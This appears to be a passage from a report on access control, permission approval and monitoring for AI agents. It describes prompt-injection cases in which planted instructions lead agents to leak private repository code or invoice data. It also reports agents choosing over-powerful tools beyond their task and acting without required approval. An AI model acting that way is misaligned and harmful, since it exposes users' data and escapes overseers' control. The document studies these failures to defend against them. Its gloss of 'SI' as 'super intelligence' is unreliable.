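Separate limits can add up to more than anyone approved. If the clerk's grant covers 100 case files and the assistant lets two sub-agents open 100 each, they could open 200 in total without either exceeding its own limit. The office needs a shared counter that checks how much of the grant remains and reserves a file in one indivisible step. If checking and reserving were separate steps, both sub-agents could claim the last file the grant allows.

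Ibrahim and Li prefer to store delegations as links in a central database, which the system consults at every request. A link can have a condition such as "only inside the office network", which the system evaluates each time. This suits changing circumstances better than a token with fixed contents, but the office's work would stop whenever the database failed. Their performance tests used large synthetic models of organisations, so performance in a working office is still uncertain.

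### Withdrawing a grant

At 10:03 the clerk notices she gave the wrong date range and cancels the task. The office revokes the grant immediately, but what happens next depends on how far each piece of work has progressed.

| What exists at 10:03 | Effect of revoking the grant | What else the office must do |
|---|---|---|
| A read that hasn't started | Blocks it, if the server checks for revocation | Nothing |
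| A token that a server accepts on its signature alone | None until 10:10 | Use shorter tokens or online checks |
| An email waiting at the mail server | Usually none | Ask the mail server to cancel it |
| A request that timed out | Blocks a retry | Find out whether the first attempt succeeded |
| Case data in the assistant's memory or a draft | None | Delete it or restrict its use |
| A sub-agent with its own token | None unless the system links the two grants | Revoke the sub-agent's grant |
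| A report the auditor has received | None | Ask her to delete it |

In the second row, the assistant has seven minutes left, enough for 420 more requests at one a second. One-minute tokens would reduce that to at most 60, but the assistant would have to renew them every minute. If the records server checked every request with the login server, withdrawal would take effect almost immediately, but a fault in the login server would stop all work. An office could reasonably use these checks for medical notes and short-lived tokens for everything else.

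Queued actions are hard to stop because they no longer depend on the assistant. The mail server accepted the message while the token was valid and may not check the token again. Shajari's numbered epochs would help only if the mail server checked the epoch number.

Retries can also duplicate an agent's actions. Conventional software gives each operation a fixed identifier, so a service can recognise and ignore a repeated request. But after a timeout, an agent may rethink the task and split one report into two emails, or use a different tool. Zhou and Zhang note that the new attempt may then not match the old identifier, so the auditor could receive the same data twice.

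Sub-agents may also work for several people. If two clerks have delegated work to the same statistics agent and the first clerk's delegation is withdrawn, cutting off the agent completely would ruin the second clerk's task. The VERA system treats each delegation as a separate link and keeps the agent's access as long as one independent, valid path of delegation remains. This is safe only if the agent keeps the clerks' data separate. Otherwise, it could go on using the first clerk's files in its work for the second.

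Microsoft advises organisations to practise disabling agents and reversing their actions before an incident. This seems worthwhile, since a drill could reveal a forgotten sub-agent or a server that accepts old tokens.

### How the four kinds of control depend on one another

Zhou and Zhang sort recent work on agent access control into four families.

| Family | What it does for the benefits office | What it relies on | What can still go wrong |
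|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Turns the clerk's request into precise rules | Rules that match what she meant | The system faithfully enforces a bad rule |
| Identity and delegation | Ties the rules to the clerk, the assistant and its sub-agents | Secret keys and up-to-date records of grants | A hijacked assistant uses a valid token |
| Enforcement | Blocks calls that break the rules | Checks on every route and accurate descriptions of tools | An allowed call carries false or harmful content |
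| Information flow | Keeps medical notes from reaching the auditor | Correct labels and complete tracking | A permitted summary is wrong |

An office that used only one of these four controls would be poorly protected. Tokens without argument checks would let the assistant send mail to anyone, and argument checks without information-flow control might let it paste a medical note into an approved report. None of the four can verify the report's accuracy.

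Writing the policy is probably the hardest part to automate. Some systems use a language model to derive the rules from the task, which saves staff from writing them by hand. If that model also reads the claimant's letter, the letter can influence the rules meant to limit its effect on the agent. Conseca avoids this by deriving rules only from material the organisation has marked as trusted.

### NIST's project on agent identity

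NIST is trying to turn these techniques into instructions that an ordinary organisation can follow. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It asked for comments by 2 April on how organisations use agents and on five technical subjects: identification, authentication, authorisation, audit records and prompt injection.

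Their questions included how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources, a difficulty that compilations also cause for secrecy labels.

The NCCoE would use commercial products to build example systems in its laboratory and publish a practice guide. Booth and colleagues suggested three settings: everyday office work, security analysis, and software development. They left out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the first version of the guide would help the benefits office but not a shop dealing with customers' agents.

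The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and the August post on credentials drew on them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October and set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for every agent to have its own accountable identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. The principles also cover consumer uses, and NIST plans demonstrations for consumers and organisations. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully satisfy all ten.

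In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still described the project as "potential" and listed its status as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the responses and set no deadline for further comments. Nine months after the concept paper, NIST had given organisations sound principles but not yet a tested design to copy.

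### Counting what one token opens

Organisations commonly give software far more access than it uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The paper also describes a common way of connecting a coding assistant to GitHub, in which the user creates an access token with a broad scope called "repo". The assistant can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository (code project) the user can reach.

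Suppose the user can reach 50 repositories, as in the paper's worked example, and asks for a summary of the open issues in one of them. The task needs two read-only tools. Counting each tool in each repository as one operation gives these rough totals.

| Grant | Operations available | Able to write |
|---|---|---|
| The broad token | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 16 × 50 = 800 |
| All tools, one repository | 40 | 16 |
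| Two read-only tools, all repositories | 2 × 50 = 100 | 0 |
| Two read-only tools, one repository | 2 | 0 |

The full narrowing removes 99.9% of the operations, but the raw count can mislead. The third grant leaves more operations than the second, and although none of them can write, the assistant can still read all the user's private projects. Security researchers exploited the broad token by planting an instruction in a public repository. An agent that read the instruction copied data from the user's private repositories and published it. A read-only token limited to that public repository would have stopped the attack.

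The user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. A token limited to the first task would not allow this, and many users would go back to the broad one.

### Lending permissions for a short time

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose starting an agent with a small set of permissions and letting it temporarily add others from a larger set that its owner chose in advance. Each addition draws on a budget that slowly refills. A separate program, the issuer, enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the model's compliance.

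Some combinations are forbidden at any price. One rule, which comes from Meta, keeps a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to send data out or change something outside. For each loan g, let w<sub>g</sub> be its power (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration) and h<sub>g</sub> a factor that starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The cost per minute is

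ρ = s × (h<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + …), where s = 1/(1 − φ),

and φ is the share of the three forbidden ingredients already present. An agent that has read public issues has one of them, so s = 1.5 and borrowing permission to read a public project's code costs 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing permission to write there as well adds a second ingredient. Then s = 3, and the cost is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

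The paper simulates two tasks. In the first, an agent fixing a build reads the code before it asks for permission to write, and returns both permissions when it finishes. It uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start. In the second, an injected instruction makes the agent borrow access to one private repository after another. Repeated borrowing takes more and more units, and the budget runs out with eight of the 48 private repositories open. The agent also tries twice to publish through a public project, but the rule on combinations blocks both attempts.

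Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the idea. The simulation includes no real model, and they say it isn't evidence that the idea works. Its most useful lesson is about design. In the simulation, the ban on combinations stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold. The ban would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception. The issuer can count only the access it knows about, so a forgotten password inside a tool would bypass both controls.

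### Experiments on excess privilege

The elastic scheme relies on agents choosing weaker permissions if they can see the cost. Two experiments have tested how agents choose between more and less powerful tools.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice (2026)* introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios in eight fields such as healthcare and databases. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager and has six tools that can do it. Three go through the normal personnel system, and the others use more power than the task needs, for example by writing directly to the database and skipping the usual checks. Each normal tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second. Six of eleven agents, in more than 30% of scenarios, chose an over-powerful tool before trying all the normal ones. Extra training to prefer weaker tools reduced this substantially, while a written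 instruction gave only limited help after errors.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool, for example "write, cost 3/10", and tested the labels with and without an instruction to use the least privilege and retry failed tools. This table compares the results with neither the labels nor the instruction to the results with both.

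| Model | Ever used an over-powerful tool | Completed the task | Completed it with normal tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 63% | 77% → 76% | 6% → 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88% → 68% | 99% → 99% | 12% → 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% → 2% | 82% → 54% | 69% → 52% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% → 51% | 67% → 82% | 4% → 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 57% | 93% → 88% | 6% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% → 39% | 96% → 90% | 19% → 51% |
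| GPT-5.2 | 16% → 2% | 67% → 68% | 51% → 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% → 3% | 20% → 23% | 12% → 20% |

Privilege labels alone mostly delayed the switch to over-powerful tools. Without labels, Qwen3.5-397B tried one normal tool to publish an article, got an error and switched to an over-powerful one. With labels, it tried all three normal tools before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and this time the tool worked. Labels that gave the tool's response time, which was irrelevant, didn't reduce over-powerful choices for any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

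Some models finished fewer tasks despite the improvement. Kimi and Qwen3.5 each finished about 5% fewer of all the tasks. Llama's drop was far larger, mainly because it began calling tools that didn't exist. Labels and instructions don't block anything, so these losses aren't false refusals. The scenarios contain no attacker, so neither experiment shows how many attacks such measures would prevent. An attacker who can rewrite a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a reassuring label, so the office should write the labels itself.

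Even with both kinds of help, half the models used an over-powerful tool in more than half of the scenarios. An office that can't tolerate this should leave the tool out of the grant. Without the temporary errors, the two smaller Qwen models used an over-powerful tool in only 6–8% of scenarios, so these rates are higher than everyday work would produce. But real services do fail, and the records server may be down when the assistant needs it for the report.

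Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished a fifth of the tasks without help because it usually tried each normal tool once, stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts that as a failure, but in the benefits office it might be the best available result, since the clerk could then decide whether to wait for the server or let the assistant use a more powerful tool.

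## When a person must approve each action

An approval covers one sensitive operation, or one extension of a grant, that a person has had a chance to examine, while a standing grant covers operations that nobody has examined yet. For example, the assistant can read any closed case under its standing grant, but it needs the clerk's approval for each report it emails. It also needs her approval to use a more powerful tool if the records server fails.

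Many agents offer a "don't ask again" button, which lets people easily turn a single approval into a permanent one. By June 2026, about half the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Many of these rules were very broad, such as one that allows any Python program and therefore almost anything.

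Zhou and Zhang point out that an approval can also go out of date if a contact's details change while a message waits in a queue. The office should then ask the clerk again.

### What triggers a request

Designers mostly use four tests to decide when an agent should stop and ask. In the benefits office they might work like this.

| Test | Goes ahead without asking | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
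| Sensitivity | Count the closed cases | Open a claimant's medical notes |
| Reversibility | Save a draft | Email the report |
| Cost | Search the office's own records | Order paid copies from an archive |
| Novelty | Use the auditor's usual address | Use an address for the first time |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) puts particular weight on whether an action can be reversed. It proposes stricter controls on sending an email or deleting a database than on drafting the email or flagging a database entry.

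Claude Code combines several of these tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read and search files freely, and edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews most other actions. It has more than twenty default rules against actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, turning off logs or sending data to a service the user never named.

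An approval trigger works only if the software recognises what an action does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a classifier that reads a tool's description and sorts the tool into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had banned a whole category, the classifier let through 14% of the tools in it. If the rule had been "ask", the user would not have been asked about those tools.

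### What the reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

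One study compared four ways of presenting approval requests, testing each on 20 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact operation and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
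| The same facts, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version included a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", with a link to the relevant log entries. The software took this statement from its own records of the agent's actions. An agent's summary would be a poor substitute, because a hijacked agent could describe the same file as monthly totals.

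Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance. Because half the requests were harmful, the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who might see one bad request a year.

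A clearer display can also make reviewers overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence.

Many real requests give reviewers little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

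### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier post. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

In a more direct test for Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

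Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A developer protecting her own code might be more careful, but probably not enough to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Yan's results were less gloomy. She had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. In a second group, a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participants, and participants approved 46.1% of the excessive ones. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had set 114 of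 their 140 rules to "ask", so most of their rules only postponed the decision.

Some of those approvals weren't mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the task as excessive. One example was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group allowed. The comparison with the third group is also less reliable because Yan recruited extra people for that group after the random assignment. Her participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read short descriptions in plain language and had only 18 actions to consider.

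Users can also respond by turning approvals off. New Claude Code users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they could hardly see or control. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the researchers had set it to "Needs approval".

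### Predicting the user's answer

Phone makers faced an earlier version of this problem. Few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, so phone makers largely switched to asking for permission when an app needed something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that this suits an app that uses a handful of resources, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one task.

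One proposal is software that learns from a person's past choices and answers permission requests for her. Researchers asked 205 people which data they would share with an imaginary assistant, then tested a prediction model on 7,563 decisions by 181 of them. The model was right 85.1% of the time. It would have granted about 350 of the 2,319 requests that people had refused (15.2%), and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed.

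If the model answered only when it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three quarters of the requests to the user. For someone with no history of past choices, its accuracy was 66.9%. People allowed 69% of the requests in the dataset, so a program that approved every request would have been slightly more accurate than that, though it would have disclosed everything.

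These results probably overstate performance somewhat, because Wu and colleagues used only firm answers of "always" or "never". A more basic limit is that a model that learns from someone who approves harmful requests through inattention will learn to approve them too. Prediction is better suited to questions of taste, such as whether to share a music history, than to spotting an attack.

### The arithmetic of missed requests

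Let N be the number of requests a reviewer gets each day, h the share that are harmful, and m the share of harmful requests that she approves. The expected number of harmful approvals a day is

N × h × m.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and she works 250 days a year. The miss rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Requests a day | Harmful requests a year | Approved if she always misses 20% | Miss rate if it rises with volume | Approved at the rising rate |
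|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 5 |
| 200 | 50 | 10 | 80% | 40 |

Ten times as many requests lead to ten times as many harmful approvals if the reviewer's miss rate stays constant, and to forty times as many if her attention declines as in the last two columns.

Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of harmful requests even early in a session, so their miss rate could rise less. At 83%, 20 requests a day would lead to about four harmful approvals a year. At the 95% miss rate later in the session, 200 requests a day would lead to about 48 harmful approvals a year. If real reviewers are this inattentive, approval gives little protection at any volume.

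Careful review also takes time. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers needed 33 seconds per request. At that rate, reviewing 200 requests a day would take almost two hours.

Reducing the requests from 200 to 20 isn't enough to move the reviewer from the bottom row to the top, because the agent still attempts the same 50 harmful actions a year. Suppose software approves the other 180 requests automatically. If it passes 45 of the 50 harmful actions to her, she approves nine and the software approves five, so 14 harmful actions go ahead instead of 40. If it does no better than chance, it passes her only five, and 46 go ahead, which is more than the 40 when she reviews every request.

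### When an agency has too few reviewers

On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that staff and budget cuts had made keeping a person in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

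Tomašev and colleagues recommend accurate, resource-intensive checks for critical work and looser checks for routine work. The Five Eyes agencies similarly want a person to approve high-impact actions.

The evidence on tired reviewers supports Rojas if he means that staff can't approve every action, but his argument is much weaker for rare actions with serious effects. Suppose the department had an agent that could stop farmers' payments, and it proposed five a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes. If nobody has that time, the department should withhold the permission to stop payments, because a staff shortage doesn't make a wrongly stopped payment less harmful. Rojas's own condition of minimal privileges also supports this. Monitoring might find the error later, but that is good enough only if the department can restore the money before the farmer needs it.

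### Alternatives to constant approval

One option is to ask fewer but better questions. The clerk could approve the assistant's plan at the start and the finished email at the end, without approving each search in between. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they already did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning with it, or afterwards, by reviewing its work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends keeping the limits in place when plans change. In Yan's study, however, the two groups that got fewer requests approved more of the excessive actions, although her simulated day may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

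If a second person reviewed each command, and each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, together they would catch only about 25%. An automatic reviewer looks much more useful. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised the total by only six, to 943. In August, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans.

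The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent.

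Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers did badly, but a developer who gets one such request a week and knows what it could break is in a very different position from a tester on her fiftieth request.

Tighter limits on an agent's access can remove the need for many approval requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that restricts an agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs something outside. This cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. A sandbox also limits the damage when a reviewer makes a mistake, which better displays and a second reviewer can't do. But a person must still decide whether the auditor should get the report, because that task requires access outside the sandbox.

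For such actions, the safest rule is to refuse when nobody answers. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that labels an action "unknown" when evidence is missing, instead of treating it as safe. When the monitor blocked both unknown and forbidden actions, the harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Refusal by default would be dangerous for equipment that must respond within seconds. In the benefits office it does little harm, because the auditor can wait until morning for the report if the clerk has gone home.
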